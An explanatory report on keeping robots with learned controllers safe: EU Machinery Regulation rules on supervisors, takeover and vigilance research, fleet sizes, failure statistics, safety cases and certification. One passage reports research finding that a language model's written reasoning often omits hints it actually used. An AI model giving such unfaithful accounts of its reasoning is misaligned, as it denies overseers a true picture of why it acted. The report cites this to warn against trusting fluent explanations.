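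A robot also has to recognise when it needs help. If a learned controller mistakes a grey glove for a casting, it detects no problem and so doesn't call anyone. Even a prompt call can come too late. In San Francisco, a Cruise car was already dragging a pedestrian when the company's remote assistants connected.

### What a supervisor may do under EU law

The European Union's Machinery Regulation sets out rules for supervisors in the chapter of Annex III on mobile machinery, so they do not apply to an arm bolted to the floor. The chapter defines autonomous mobile machinery as machinery with a mode in which it ensures all its essential safety functions "without permanent interaction of an operator". The supervisor is the person responsible for supervising this machinery, and receives information and gives "limited orders" through a remote link called the "supervisory function". The surveillance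 is "non permanent" by definition, so the supervisor need not watch the whole time.

Section 3.2.4 requires a supervisory function "where relevant". It allows the supervisor only to stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and a safe state. These orders must work only when the supervisor can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or indirectly, such as by camera, and the protective devices are operational. The machine must not be able to operate when the function is inactive.

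The three orders do not cover ordinary remote work, such as an employee in another city taking over a humanoid's arms to pick up a box it dropped. The regulation treats a person who guides a machine's movement by remote control as a "driver" and sets separate rules for remote-controlled machinery. Such machinery must stop automatically if the driver loses control, if it detects a fault in a safety-related part, or if no validation signal arrives within a set time. A company that offers both supervision and remote control must meet both sets of rules, and the robot should show which mode it is in.

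Section 3.2.4 also requires that the supervisor receive a "complete and accurate view" of the machine's operation, and an alert when an unforeseen or dangerous situation exists or is impending and requires intervention. Warning of impending trouble is hard with a learned controller. *EgoOddball* (2026), a November audit of methods for detecting robot failures, concluded that useful warning before a failure begins has not been confirmed. It recommends measuring lead time from when the warning is delivered, because processing and transmission use up some of the time available. If a supervisor needs 13 seconds to respond, even a correct warning delivered two seconds before a collision comes too late.

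### If the supervisor loses the video

Suppose a warehouse robot's camera fails while its data connection still works. Read literally, section 3.2.4 disables the remote stop as well as the start and move orders, because it allows all three only when the supervisor can see. A failed laser scanner would have the same effect, because the section also requires working protective devices. In either case, the supervisor would lose the remote stop when it is most likely to be needed.

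Other provisions reduce the problem, partly because a supervisor does not need the remote stop if the robot has already stopped. Without video, the supervisor hardly has a complete and accurate view, so a maker could treat the supervisory function as inactive. The robot would then have to stop operating by itself. Section 1.4.3 requires moving parts to stop, or not to start, if a component of a protective device fails. The emergency stop must remain available at all times, and under section 1.2.6 an interrupted network connection must not lead to a hazardous situation.

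The literal reading still causes trouble if the robot keeps running. For example, the video might freeze on an image of an empty aisle without the software detecting it, and a worker might phone to say that the robot has pinned a colleague against a shelf. If the supervisor then reports the frozen picture, software that follows the literal text would lock the stop button.

The sensible reading is that the sight condition restricts starting and moving a robot, and that a remote stop should always work. Starting or moving a robot without seeing it is far more dangerous than stopping it. There is an argument for requiring sight even for a stop, since a robot that halts in a fire door or halfway through a step can create a new danger. But the designer already has to make the robot stop safely without relying on the supervisor's judgement.

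A harmonised standard could state explicitly that the remote stop must work whenever any connection exists. If the operator had no usable picture for more than a set time, the robot would make a controlled stop, and it could not start or move again until the picture returned. A running time code in each video frame would let the software detect a frozen image.

### The robot's own safety functions

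Section 3.3 requires an autonomous mobile machine to perform its safety functions "by itself", even when a supervisor gives the orders. If a supervisor sends a robot to a parking bay and someone steps into its path, the robot has to brake without waiting for another order. The regulation also requires such machines to work in an enclosed, guarded zone, to have devices that detect people, animals and other obstacles, or both, depending on the risk assessment.

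A maker therefore cannot replace the scanner with a person watching a screen. The rule is especially important for learned controllers, because their makers might otherwise rely on a human supervisor to handle every scene missing from the training data. Research on drivers and remote operators supports the rule.

### How long people take to take over

Liang and colleagues reviewed 100 articles on drivers who have to resume control of an automated car. They define takeover time as the interval from the car's request to the driver's first conscious steering or braking. A 2019 meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues found an average of 2.72 seconds across 520 cases, with the averages of individual studies ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. In records from four manufacturers' real cars, the average was 1.14 seconds.

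Average takeover times are a poor basis for design because some people take much longer. In one simulator experiment covered by the review, young drivers in dense traffic took 3.52 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.17. If the times followed a bell curve, about one driver in 44 would need more than 5.9 seconds. The real share is probably higher, because takeover times typically have a long tail of slow responses.

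These drivers were sitting in the car and received a request to take over, but a remote supervisor may be doing something else and has to work out what is happening from a screen. Newcastle University's *Distractions significantly delay remote drivers' reaction time* (2024) reports that reading slowed remote drivers' reactions by 5.3 seconds on average in a test the university led with a real automated vehicle.

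Better alerts can help people respond faster. In a driving experiment in *Vigilance Decrement Measurement, Prediction, and Intervention Design in Safety-Critical Environments* (2026), drivers responded significantly faster to an emergency-style warning than to a calmer one. More warning time helps only up to a point. Liang and colleagues found that drivers take over less well when they are given an unnecessarily long time to do so, and cite evidence that drivers can mistake a very early request for a false alarm.

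Vibration may convey danger better than video. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026) had 18 people monitor a simulated car and a simulated drone while up to three other vehicles converged on the monitored vehicle. Participants rated their awareness higher with a vest that vibrated on the side of the hazard than with video alone, even when the vest was used with the screens off, and it did not increase their workload. However, self-ratings partly measure confidence, and the simulation provided the location of every hazard, whereas a real robot could not trigger the vest for a person it had not recognised.

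### Attention during long monitoring

Norman Mackworth's 1948 experiments, inspired by wartime radar operators, showed that people become less likely to detect rare, brief signals the longer they watch for them. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) traces how later researchers separated two explanations for this decline. Watchers may become less able to tell a signal from harmless activity, or they may demand stronger evidence before they report one.

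Supervisors may fail to stop a robot for different reasons, which call for different remedies. A clearer display helps supervisors who can no longer tell a dangerous movement from a harmless one. It helps less when they recognise the danger but hesitate because their last ten stops were unnecessary. In that case, their employer would have to accept more needless stops.

Vigilance can decline quickly. *Vigilance and Automation* (Wohleber et al., 2019) cites an experiment in which people became worse at detecting threat warnings during a 32.4-minute simulated task. Drivers who monitored a simulated partially automated car for 40 minutes also detected fewer hazards over time.

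The psychologist Peter Hancock objects that the decline in vigilance arises largely because laboratory experimenters impose a dull task that nobody would choose. However, *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* reports that similar lapses occur in realistic driving, surveillance and military monitoring. Hancock's point suggests giving supervisors more varied work, but supervising a reliable robot is the kind of dull task he describes. If a robot needs a human to stop it once in 1,000 hours, someone who watches it for 40 hours a week will have to do so about once every six months.

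A person can also look engaged and still miss mistakes. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied people checking software agents' work, some of which contained defects with no visible sign of failure. Participants were often highly confident after missing one. They resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came between the two. The samples are small and the agents were not robots, but the result suggests that one visible failure will not keep a supervisor alert for long.

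The Uber test car that killed a woman in Tempe in 2018 had a safety operator in the driver's seat. US investigators found that the operator had been looking at her phone. Prosecutors charged her, but punishing one operator does not make the next one better at monitoring. A better solution is to design machines so that monitoring them does not take lengthy concentration, as the Machinery Regulation requires. Employers can also rotate supervisors and schedule breaks.

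### How many robots one person can watch

Researchers estimate how many robots one person can handle with a measure called fan-out. *FleetScape* (2026) describes it as based on activity time and interaction time. In its simplest form:

fan-out = activity time / interaction time

Activity time is how long a robot stays usefully active, counted from when a person starts attending to it. Interaction time is how long the person spends on the robot each time. If the activity time is ten minutes and the interaction time is one minute, one person can handle at most ten robots.

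The formula measures productivity and is a poor measure of safety. A robot may work for nine minutes without help and still be able to hurt someone within half a second at any point in that time. A supervisor can leave it unattended only if its own safety functions protect people in the meantime.

The best recent evidence on fleet size comes from a Coventry University experiment described in *Do Not Adjust Your Set!* (Bogg and Birrell, 2026). In it, 24 people watched fleets of three, five, seven and nine simulated self-driving cars for 15 minutes each. They had to identify cars that were stuck and hand them over to a separate operator. *Overloaded, underloaded or in control* (2025) reports the main results. Participants understood the situation best with five cars and monitored best with five to seven. With three cars, they often called for help unnecessarily.

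The paper's abstract says that people could cope with temporary surges to nine cars without a significant loss of performance, but Coventry University's summary says that performance "dropped considerably". Both could be right if the drop was noticeable but varied too much among the 24 people to be statistically significant.

Five to seven per supervisor is not a safe limit for robots. In the experiment, participants decided whether a car needed help only after it had stopped, so nobody had to prevent a collision. Each car produced a case that might need help about every ten minutes, or one every two minutes in a fleet of five. That is frequent enough to keep people alert for a quarter of an hour, but it is little evidence of how alert they would stay during an eight-hour shift in which almost nothing happens.

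The participants also relied heavily on what the cars reported, and a supervisor who does this adds little protection when the robot's own assessment is wrong. They intervened 92 percent of the time when a car asked for help and held back 94 percent of the time when it did not. A car's border normally turned amber after the car had been stationary for ten seconds. When the researchers withheld this colour change, participants intervened more often, whether or not the car needed help. Bogg and Birrell suggest that the amber border reassured people that the car was aware of its situation, and warn that this reassurance could be harmful in a real failure.

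Supervision can fail even when a person watches only one robot. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) asked 27 people to watch a simulated robot explore four tunnels and help it once in each by setting a new destination. The 11 novices intervened earlier than the others, and their help did not measurably increase how much the robot explored compared with leaving it alone. Yet the novices were about as confident as the five experts. In one tunnel, the robot chose a long route it had already explored, without getting stuck, and only a few people noticed.

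Most participants wanted the robot to ask for help. That would work if it were stuck against a wall, but a robot that took the wrong route without detecting a problem would not ask.

A supervisor who has to solve one robot's problem stops watching the rest. *Introducing ROADS* (2025) cites earlier work on how many extra operators a fleet needs while one vehicle is under manual control. The Coventry experiment kept supervisors free to watch by having someone else solve the robots' problems, and a company that applies its results should do the same.

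The Machinery Regulation sets no maximum number of robots per supervisor. US rules for small drones allow one person to fly or observe only one drone at a time without a waiver, according to *GURU* (2026). A fixed number would suit robots poorly, because a slow cart in a fenced hall needs less attention than a humanoid in a shop. A standard could instead require the maker to state a maximum fleet size per supervisor and support it with tests that last a full shift and include rare failures and failures that the robot does not report.

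### Showing what the robot will do and why

People can keep out of a robot's way if they know what it is about to do. Under section 1.1.6 of the Machinery Regulation, a self-evolving machine must communicate what it plans to do and why. Where relevant, it must also respond to people appropriately, for example through words, gestures or body movement.

The duty to communicate plans covers only "operators", whom the regulation defines as people who install, operate, adjust, maintain, clean, repair or move the machine. A visitor walking past is at most an "exposed person", meaning someone inside the danger zone. A maker could therefore meet this duty by showing the robot's plans on a technician's tablet, without informing the visitor.

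Experiments suggest that untrained people can use such signals if they resemble human ones. In *Meet Me Where I'm Gazing* (2014), Moon and colleagues had a robot hand water bottles to 102 untrained people, who reached for the bottle earlier when the robot looked at the handover location. In *Using Human-Inspired Signals to Disambiguate Navigational Intentions* (2020), Hart and colleagues found that people passing a robot in a corridor interpreted the gaze of a virtual head on the robot more easily than a flashing turn signal.

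These experiments measured how well people coordinated with the robot, not whether they avoided injury. A clear signal can also increase the danger if it is wrong. Someone who sees the robot look left will step to the right, and if the robot then turns right, it will walk into them.

A learned controller makes it harder for a robot to signal its next movements reliably. A vision-language-action (VLA) model typically plans only about a second ahead, so a light that projects the robot's path onto the floor can show only about a second of movement. That gives a person enough time to avoid a slow robot but not a fast arm.

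Explaining why the robot moves is even harder. A vision-language-action (VLA) model outputs joint positions without reasons. The maker could add a language model that displays "moving left to avoid your hand", but the actual cause might be a shadow on the bench. Even a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers can leave out what influenced it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned this only 25 percent of the time on average. Newer models may disclose more of what influenced them, but a fluent explanation still doesn't prove why the robot moved.

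Makers can test a robot's stated reason for a movement by changing the supposed cause. Suppose the stated reason is that the arm moved left to avoid a worker's hand. If the arm still moves left after engineers remove the hand from the camera image and change nothing else, avoiding the hand was probably not the reason. A standard could require such tests before a robot displays explanations to users. Until the explanations pass, it is safer to show the planned movement and the objects the robot has detected. If the display labels a worker's glove as a casting, the worker can see the mistake without an explanation.

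### Bystanders at home and in public

A factory can train its workers and show them the emergency stop, but a child visiting a friend's home or a shopper who meets a delivery robot has no training and may not know where the button is. Remote supervision does not easily fill this gap, because if a company's employee needs to see a household robot's working area, the company needs a camera view of someone's kitchen or bedroom.

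In the IEEE Spectrum interview *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026), Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher at South Korea's Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, argues that the revision of ISO 13482, the standard for service robots, avoids the hardest problem. He says a robot and a person change each other's behaviour, so safety "emerges from the relationship" and is not a fixed property of the machine. For example, a robot may slow down because an older man is approaching. He takes this as an invitation to pass, but the robot has meanwhile found a clear path and sets off again.

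Lee acknowledges that the standard covers risk assessment, and that related guidance recognises hazards such as unpredictable behaviour and wrong autonomous decisions. He objects that the standard lacks any means of enforcement, and has no binding criteria or test methods for hazards that arise from the interaction. The objection about enforcement is partly misdirected, because governments and courts, not standards committees, enforce safety rules. But authorities have little to check a robot against if the standard contains no measurable requirement.

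Lee also notes that the older adults meant to use many care robots are not systematically represented in the working groups, and asks whose behaviour the standard treats as normal. The answer matters because someone who walks at half a metre per second needs more than three seconds to get clear of a humanoid 163 centimetres tall that is about to fall. ISO 13855's formula for safety distances leaves out anyone under 14, so it would be a poor guide in a home with a toddler.

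Lee thinks engineers cannot solve this by restricting where the robot works, because a robot that is safe only in tidy rooms with healthy adults is not really a household robot. Lee is right about the rooms and the people, but a maker can still limit the robot's speed, force, weight and tasks. A light robot on a stable base that never handles knives or hot oil is less useful than a humanoid cook, but its safety depends much less on how a child behaves.

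A revised standard could base a test on Lee's criticism, using people who have received no instructions, including older adults and people who use walking aids. They would meet the robot in a doorway, interrupt its work and misread its signals, while researchers recorded how close it came and how fast it moved. Child-sized dummies could replace children in the dangerous trials. The robot would pass only if it stayed within its limits without relying on anyone to press a button, give it an order or understand what it was about to do.

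## Testing and certifying the safety functions

If the maker can't rely on anyone to press a button in time, it has to show that the robot's safety functions work. For a conventional stop, much of the evidence comes from tests that component suppliers ran before anyone designed the robot, but no supplier can provide such data for a learned controller.

### Why relays have failure rates

A supplier tests contactors by switching a batch of them on and off until they wear out. The result is a figure called B10D, the number of operations by which 10 percent of the batch has failed dangerously. ISO 13849-1 converts it into a mean time to dangerous failure:

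mean time = B10D / (0.1 × operations per year)

Suppose a contactor has a B10D of 1.3 million operations and the arm beside the inspection bench stops every five minutes, day and night, or 105,120 times a year. The contactor's mean time to dangerous failure is then 124 years, or about 1.1 million hours. If the arm stopped once an hour, the mean time would be twelve times as long.

The test is quick because a rig can switch a contactor once a second and reach 1.3 million operations in 15 days. The result applies across workplaces because contactors of one type are nearly identical and wear out in much the same way in a bakery as in a car plant.

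A neural network's dangerous failures depend on the scenes it meets, not on wear, and running it a million times on one image tests only that image. In *Einsatz von KI im Maschinenschutz*, an article in the German accident insurers' journal, Beckers (2025) explains that tiny changes in conditions can greatly affect an AI system's decision. A success with one casting therefore proves little about the next. Beckers concludes that classical methods cannot provide a rigorous safety proof for AI, and that the methods in ISO 13849 and IEC 61508 apply only partly to it.

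### What a record without failures proves

The obvious substitute for component data is a long record of operation. If dangerous failures happen at a constant rate λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in *N* hours is e^(−λ*N*). The 95 percent upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

λ = −ln(0.05)/*N* ≈ 3/*N*

To show a dangerous failure rate of at most 10⁻⁷ per hour, the boundary between PL d and PL e, a maker needs about 30 million hours of operation without a dangerous failure. That is more than 3,400 years for one robot running continuously, or 3,000 hours each for 10,000 robots. Each dangerous failure increases the number of hours needed.

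| Dangerous failures seen | 95% upper bound per hour | Hours needed to show 10⁻⁷ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/*N* | 30 million |
| 1 | 4.7/*N* | 47 million |
| 2 | 6.3/*N* | 63 million |
| 3 | 7.8/*N* | 78 million |

For a function that acts only occasionally, engineers can count trials instead of hours. If each stop fails with probability *p*, the 95 percent upper bound on *p* after *n* successes is the solution of (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05. The Siemens wireless trials had twelve stops without a fall, which gives a bound of 22 percent. Reaching a bound of 1 percent takes 299 successful stops, and 0.1 percent takes 2,995. Even 0.1 percent is far too high for a robot that has to stop once an hour, because it allows one failed stop every 1,000 hours, while the weakest PL d function fails once every million hours.

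These calculations assume that the trials are independent, but hours of operation from one fleet often are not. Suppose the 10,000 robots work at 20 sites, and the controller fails only under a certain kind of lamp. The fleet has then tested only 20 lighting arrangements, however many hours it has run. Even if the controller never fails at these sites, up to 14 percent of similar sites could still have the dangerous lamp.

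The conditions must also match real use, because hours of operation around trained staff in identical overalls are weak evidence that a robot will be safe in a shop full of customers. The maker also has to notice failures when they happen. A person detector that misses everyone in a wheelchair will show no sign of this fault until someone in a wheelchair comes near the robot, and even then the failure may not cause an injury. An absence of injuries is therefore much weaker evidence than an absence of dangerous failures.

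Finally, the software has to stay the same. If the maker retrains the network every month, 10,000 robots collect 7.3 million hours on each version, which supports a bound of only about 4 × 10⁻⁷. The count then restarts with the next version, because even a small change, such as retraining on grey gloves, can alter what the network does with bare hands. Hours from earlier versions count only as far as the maker can show that behaviour in the old scenes has not got worse.

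### Simulation, injected faults and worst cases

Simulation is the cheapest way to collect more trials, since a data centre can run thousands of virtual robots at once. But the real robot can fail where the simulated one succeeds:

real failures ≤ simulated failures + failures that the simulator misses

If engineers repeat 200 simulated stops on the real robot and find no case where the simulator missed a failure, the true rate of such misses could still be as high as 1.5 percent. A billion more simulated stops would not lower that bound, so the number of real comparison runs limits what engineers can prove by simulation.

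The stoppability monitor for the Unitree humanoid missed more than twice as large a share of unsafe states when the simulated floor had unusually high friction. Simulation is therefore more useful when it varies friction, load and sensor noise than when it repeats the same ideal conditions many times.

In fault injection, testers break something on purpose, for example by freezing the camera image or, as in the Siemens trials, cutting the safety connection. The method works well for parts whose possible faults engineers can list, such as cables and sensors, but less well for neural networks, which can misread a scene in more ways than anyone can list.

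With a trusted layer between the network and the motors, engineers don't need that list. They can disconnect the network and send the layer the worst commands directly, such as full speed toward the worker. An arm with seven joints, each moving forward at full speed, backward at full speed or not at all, has 2,187 possible combinations. Trying each from 1,000 starting positions takes about 2.2 million runs, which is practical in simulation, and engineers can repeat a sample on the real arm. If the layer stops every dangerous command in these tests, engineers have much less need to know why the network might produce one.

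Engineers can also use a program to search for bad cases. It might change the light, the glove and the position of the hand, keep the changes that bring the gripper closer to the hand, and try again. This finds rare failures much faster than random testing. PRISM, the sampling method in the stoppability study, similarly concentrated on the monitor's largest errors, so the monitor caught more unsafe states.

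The share of tests that fail in such a search is a poor guide to how often the robot will fail at work, because the program picks scenes likely to cause failure. To estimate the failure rate at work, the engineer has to weight each kind of scene by how often it occurs there. If a hand is near the gripper in 1 percent of movements, and 2 of 500 tests of such movements fail, the estimated rate from this cause is 0.01 × 2/500, or one in 25,000 movements. If the hand is there in 3 percent of movements, the rate triples. A search that finds no failures may have missed the scenes that cause them.

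### Proof and the safety case

Engineers can sometimes replace testing with proof for the trusted layer. A stop circuit with 20 on/off inputs has 1,048,576 input combinations, and a computer can check that every dangerous one cuts the power. For continuous quantities such as speed and distance, engineers can prove that the robot always brakes in time if the delay, deceleration and sensor error stay within stated limits. They still have to measure whether these values stay within the limits, so each assumption in the proof becomes an item in the test plan.

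Proof also helps when an AI tool has written the safety software, because a proof about the finished program depends less on who or what wrote it. Beckers notes that software written by AI is ordinary software, but that assessors also examine how developers produced it, and that functional safety standards require qualified tools, which AI tools cannot easily become.

No single method covers the whole robot, so the maker needs a way to combine them. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each step. For the arm beside the bench, part of it might look like this:

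| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The arm stops before a worker can reach it | Component data, and measured stopping times at full load |
| No output of the network can delay the stop | Wiring plan, proof of the stop logic, tests with the worst commands |
| The scanner sees everyone who approaches | Tests from every direction, including people leaning in from above |
| Retraining leaves these claims true | Update procedure and test results for each version |

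UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, sets out what a safety case for an autonomous product should contain. It is used mainly for self-driving vehicles. It lists hazards and design problems that the maker must address or justify leaving out, and requires an independent assessment, but prescribes no particular technology or pass mark. It also calls for indicators that would reveal in service that a claim in the safety case is false. For the arm, one indicator could be how often a hand comes within 10 centimetres of the moving gripper. If the safety case predicts that this never happens, one occurrence is enough reason to re-examine the argument, even if nobody has been injured.

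Kube and colleagues surveyed robot models and concluded that progress toward industrial use depends more on building safety into systems that others can audit than on isolated benchmark successes.

Safety cases are prone to bias because the people who write them usually want to sell the product. In 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The official review found that the people preparing the aircraft's safety case had missed dangers it should have revealed, partly because they assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. An assessor should therefore have the time and authority to look for evidence against each claim in a safety case.

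### When EU law requires an outside assessor

Makers of most machines may assess their own products under the EU's Machinery Regulation. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* (2023) lists six categories that always need third-party assessment, two of which concern learned software. One is safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" that ensure safety functions. The other is machinery with such systems built in. A person-detecting camera would fall into the first category if sold separately and the second if built into a humanoid.

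The third party is a notified body, a testing organisation that an EU country has designated for the purpose. EU law lets the maker choose between three routes. The notified body can examine a sample of the design, after which the maker checks that every unit matches it; assess the maker's whole quality system; or examine each machine individually, which suits one-off installations. Makers of some other risky machines do not need a notified body if they follow a harmonised standard in full, but this exemption does not cover the two machine-learning categories.

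Guidance in the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs)* (2026) limits the examination to the built-in learned system and excludes the rest of the machine. A detector could therefore pass even if its robot takes too long to stop. The certificate should state the detector's response time and the conditions in which it works, so that the integrator can account for them when calculating the separation distance.

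A learned controller that only moves castings does not need assessment by a notified body if conventional safety functions protect the worker. Balancing robots are harder to classify. The regulation defines a safety function as one that serves a protective measure and whose failure could increase a risk. If a humanoid relies on learned software to stay upright during a protective stop, that software arguably fits the definition.

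Beckers recommends using AI for now as an assistance function, which adds to the required safeguards without counting toward the risk reduction. The German test bodies' procedure for such functions, GS-BAU-70, requires that they create no new hazards and that the operator can understand their limits. Using AI this way seems to avoid the need for a notified body, but the position is less clear since the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. A recital in the amending regulation links the term "safety function" to the purpose the provider intends, such as preventing or mitigating risks to people. This excludes software that makes a robot faster or more convenient, but an extra function that stops the robot to protect people is harder to exclude. The Machinery Regulation has its own definition, however, so a maker can still argue that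 losing the extra stop leaves the required protection intact.

Notified bodies also have little to assess AI safety functions against. At the European Commission's *8th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2025), the rapporteur for the European standards bodies knew of no machinery committee working specifically on AI, and suggested that few machines used AI-based safety systems. Under the 2026 amendment, following the relevant AI Act standards gives a presumption of conformity until machinery standards for high-risk AI exist. But according to *Regulierte Intelligenz* (Gorenflos López, 2025), those standards cover general subjects such as data quality, accuracy and human oversight. They are unlikely to specify how quickly a detector must recognise a hand among castings.

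### Whether a frozen model is "self-evolving"

Most robot makers train a network, freeze its parameters and install it. The robot therefore does not learn between updates. The regulation does not define "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether a person detector with frozen parameters needs assessment by a notified body. The duties to keep a self-evolving machine within a defined movement space and to communicate its planned actions also depend on this term.

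Launer and Karrasch (2026), in *Die EU-Maschinenverordnung*, a presentation for the law firm Osborne Clarke, take the narrow view that a fully trained system which no longer develops is not covered. This is the more natural reading of "self-evolving". It also fits the regulation's rule on risk assessment, quoted by IBF Solutions, which covers hazards that are foreseeable at the time of sale as an "intended evolution" of the machine's behaviour, because a frozen network will not evolve. If every trained model were self-evolving, the term would also add little to "machine learning". *Control systems in the new regulation*, from the French engineering reference Techniques de l'Ingénieur, treats self-evolving behaviour and machine learning as separate properties.

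The testing company Intertek (2025) argues that the term "self-evolving" also covers frozen neural networks, because behaviour that emerged from training is hard to predict whether or not training continues. Intertek sells assurance services for AI and would gain business from this broad reading, but the argument has support elsewhere. CEN's *Gap-analysis of harmonised standards for machinery against the new Machinery Regulation* (2024) records questions from a webinar, including one that put the narrow reading to the European Commission's machinery officer. The answer was that a system should count as self-evolving if nobody can predict how it will react, but only where a safety function is concerned. According to another answer, "partially" sets no threshold and is there to close a loophole.

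Recital 55 of the regulation, which Gorenflos López reproduces, partly supports each side. It exempts software that cannot learn or evolve and is programmed only to carry out certain automated functions. A frozen network arguably meets the first condition, but it is harder to see how it meets the second, because nobody programmed its responses. Gorenflos López, who works for the German machinery association VDMA, notes that software could fall at many points between the two extremes.

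The history of the law supports the broad reading. The original proposal, in a version published by the law firm Taylor Wessing (2022), names two separate concerns: updates that change a machine's behaviour after sale, and whether makers can fully assess the risks of machine learning. The second concern is just as serious when the network is frozen. The narrow reading would also leave almost nothing in the two categories, since only a small share of AI applications keep learning in use, according to Intertek.

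No official guidance settles the matter. The Machinery Regulation Editorial Group (2025), which is drafting the Commission's guide to the regulation, expected first drafts by February 2026. By April, its *Status report following Editorial Group meeting on 09.04.2026* (2026) recorded a "wide variety of positions" on AI safety functions. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reports that the Commission's expert group approved four chapters of its guide on 5 November 2026, none of them on AI, and that the AI draft still lacked the drafters' full approval. The Commission's guide will not be binding. National authorities will decide first, and the EU Court of Justice will make the final decision.

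Although the wording favours the narrow reading, the purpose favours the broad one and probably counts for more where people's safety depends on the software. A maker who puts a frozen network in a safety function would therefore be wise to use a notified body. This may mean paying for an examination that the law does not require, but a maker without a certificate will have sold every robot under the wrong procedure if the broad reading is correct. The guide could remove the doubt by stating that a safety function that results from training is covered, whether or not it continues to learn after sale.

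### Which updates need a new assessment

The regulation deals with changes mainly through its definition of "substantial modification", which was not designed for monthly retraining. The definition covers only changes that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan, that create a new hazard or increase a risk, and that call for certain new protective measures. A manufacturer who plans to retrain every month can argue that retraining is never a substantial modification. The guide's drafters reported "slow progress" on this topic too.

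Other provisions partly fill the gap. From the start, the risk assessment must cover the planned evolution of a self-evolving machine. Under the procedure for examining a sample design, the maker must tell the notified body about changes that may affect conformity and get additional approval for them. The certificate lasts at most five years, and a maker who retrains monthly would release 60 versions in that time.

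A workable rule would depend on whether the change can affect a safety function, rather than on how many parameters it alters:

| Change | Needed before release | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained controller, with independent safety functions unchanged | Regression test, and a count of how often the safety functions have to act | Maker's safety team, separate from the developers |
| Security fix that leaves the network and safety limits alone | Regression test | The same team |
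| New tool, heavier load, new task or new site | New risk assessment of the installation | Integrator |
| Changed stop logic, speed limit or protected zone | New assessment of that safety function | Maker's safety team, or the notified body if the function is learned |
| Retrained person detector or balance software that people's safety depends on | New statistical tests and approval | Notified body |

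A regression test repeats a fixed set of earlier tests to check whether an update has broken something that used to work. Suppose a new controller passes all 10,000 stored scenes that the old one passed. We can then be 95 percent confident that it has got worse in at most 0.03 percent of such scenes. The test is useful for catching a bad update, but it can't show a failure rate anywhere near as low as 10⁻⁷ per hour. A regression test is therefore enough only when something other than the retrained network protects people.

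The scenes also lose their value as tests once developers train on them, because the network can learn those scenes without improving on others. The safety team should keep some scenes secret and replace them regularly.

The number of safety stops matters because a new controller that reaches its limits more often triggers more stops, which wear out the contactors faster. If that happens, the safety team should reject the update or recalculate the performance level.

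Fully approving every new detector would be slow, and robots would keep running a version with a known flaw in the meantime. The notified body could instead approve a change plan in advance that states what the maker may retrain, with which data, and which tests the result must pass. An update within the plan would need only a check of the test results, and any other update would need a full examination. The US Food and Drug Administration already accepts such plans for medical devices that use AI. The EU has a precedent for examining only what has changed. At the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), officials explained that machines with certificates under the old directive can obtain a supplementary certificate that covers only AI safety.

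Customers can change the software as well. Some AI models for robots need so few examples to adapt that a factory could retrain its own arm in an afternoon. If the manufacturer did not foresee this retraining and the arm now needs new safeguards that alter its safety controls, the factory has made a substantial modification and takes on the manufacturer's duties, perhaps without realising it. The manufacturer should state in the instructions what retraining customers may do, and lock the parts of the software that a safety function depends on.

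## The rules in force and their dates

The EU rules on outside assessment and updates will apply from 20 January 2027, when the Machinery Regulation replaces the Machinery Directive of 2006. The directive already requires stop controls and emergency stops, but it has no rules for machines that learn.

The rules that apply to each individual robot depend on when its maker or importer first supplies it in the EU. If a maker sells a robot to a distributor on 19 January, the distributor can still sell it in March under the old rules. An identical robot that the maker first supplies on 21 January must meet the new ones.

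### Which robots the Machinery Regulation covers

The regulation mainly binds manufacturers, including companies that build a machine for their own use. A carmaker that assembles its own robot cell therefore has the same design duties as a robot company.

The basic definition of machinery is a set of linked parts joined "for a specific application". An arm without a gripper usually has no such application, so it is only "partly completed machinery", and whoever builds it into a working installation becomes the manufacturer of the whole. A humanoid that lacks only the software for its intended task already counts as machinery. A humanoid advertised by its maker for a particular job, such as moving boxes, has a specific application. A maker might argue that a general-purpose humanoid has none, but accepting this would give the most versatile robots the lightest duties.

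The regulation excludes machines specially designed for military or police use, or for temporary use in laboratory research. The research exemption doesn't cover a standard humanoid that a company tries out on its production line.

Household robots are the least certain case. The regulation excludes household appliances for domestic use if they fall under the EU directives on low-voltage or radio equipment. A home robot with Wi-Fi is radio equipment, and one that cooks and cleans does the work of a household appliance. If it counts as a household appliance, the regulation's rules on learning machines don't apply to it. The radio directive does require safety, but its safety objectives come from the low-voltage directive, which covers non-electrical dangers that experience has revealed, and there is little experience yet of humanoid robots in kitchens.

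The EU's General Product Safety Regulation would fill part of this gap because it requires companies to consider a consumer product's learning functions when they assess its safety, but it has no detailed rules on stopping. The Commission could settle the question by stating in its guide to the Machinery Regulation that a robot with arms strong enough to injure someone is not a household appliance.

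### What the regulation requires of robots that learn

Section 1.2.1 of Annex III, on control systems, says that "errors in the control system logic shall not lead to hazardous situations". This rule applies to every machine, whether or not it learns. Misclassifying a grey glove as a casting is arguably such an error. If so, a maker who cannot rule out these errors needs a trusted layer that keeps them from hurting anyone, even if the network's parameters are frozen and the disputed term "self-evolving" is read not to cover it.

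The section adds requirements for machines with self-evolving behaviour that are designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy. The control system must not cause such a machine to act beyond its "defined task and movement space". The movement limit is easier to enforce than the task limit, because a safety controller can compare the gripper's position with a virtual boundary without any information about what the robot is doing.

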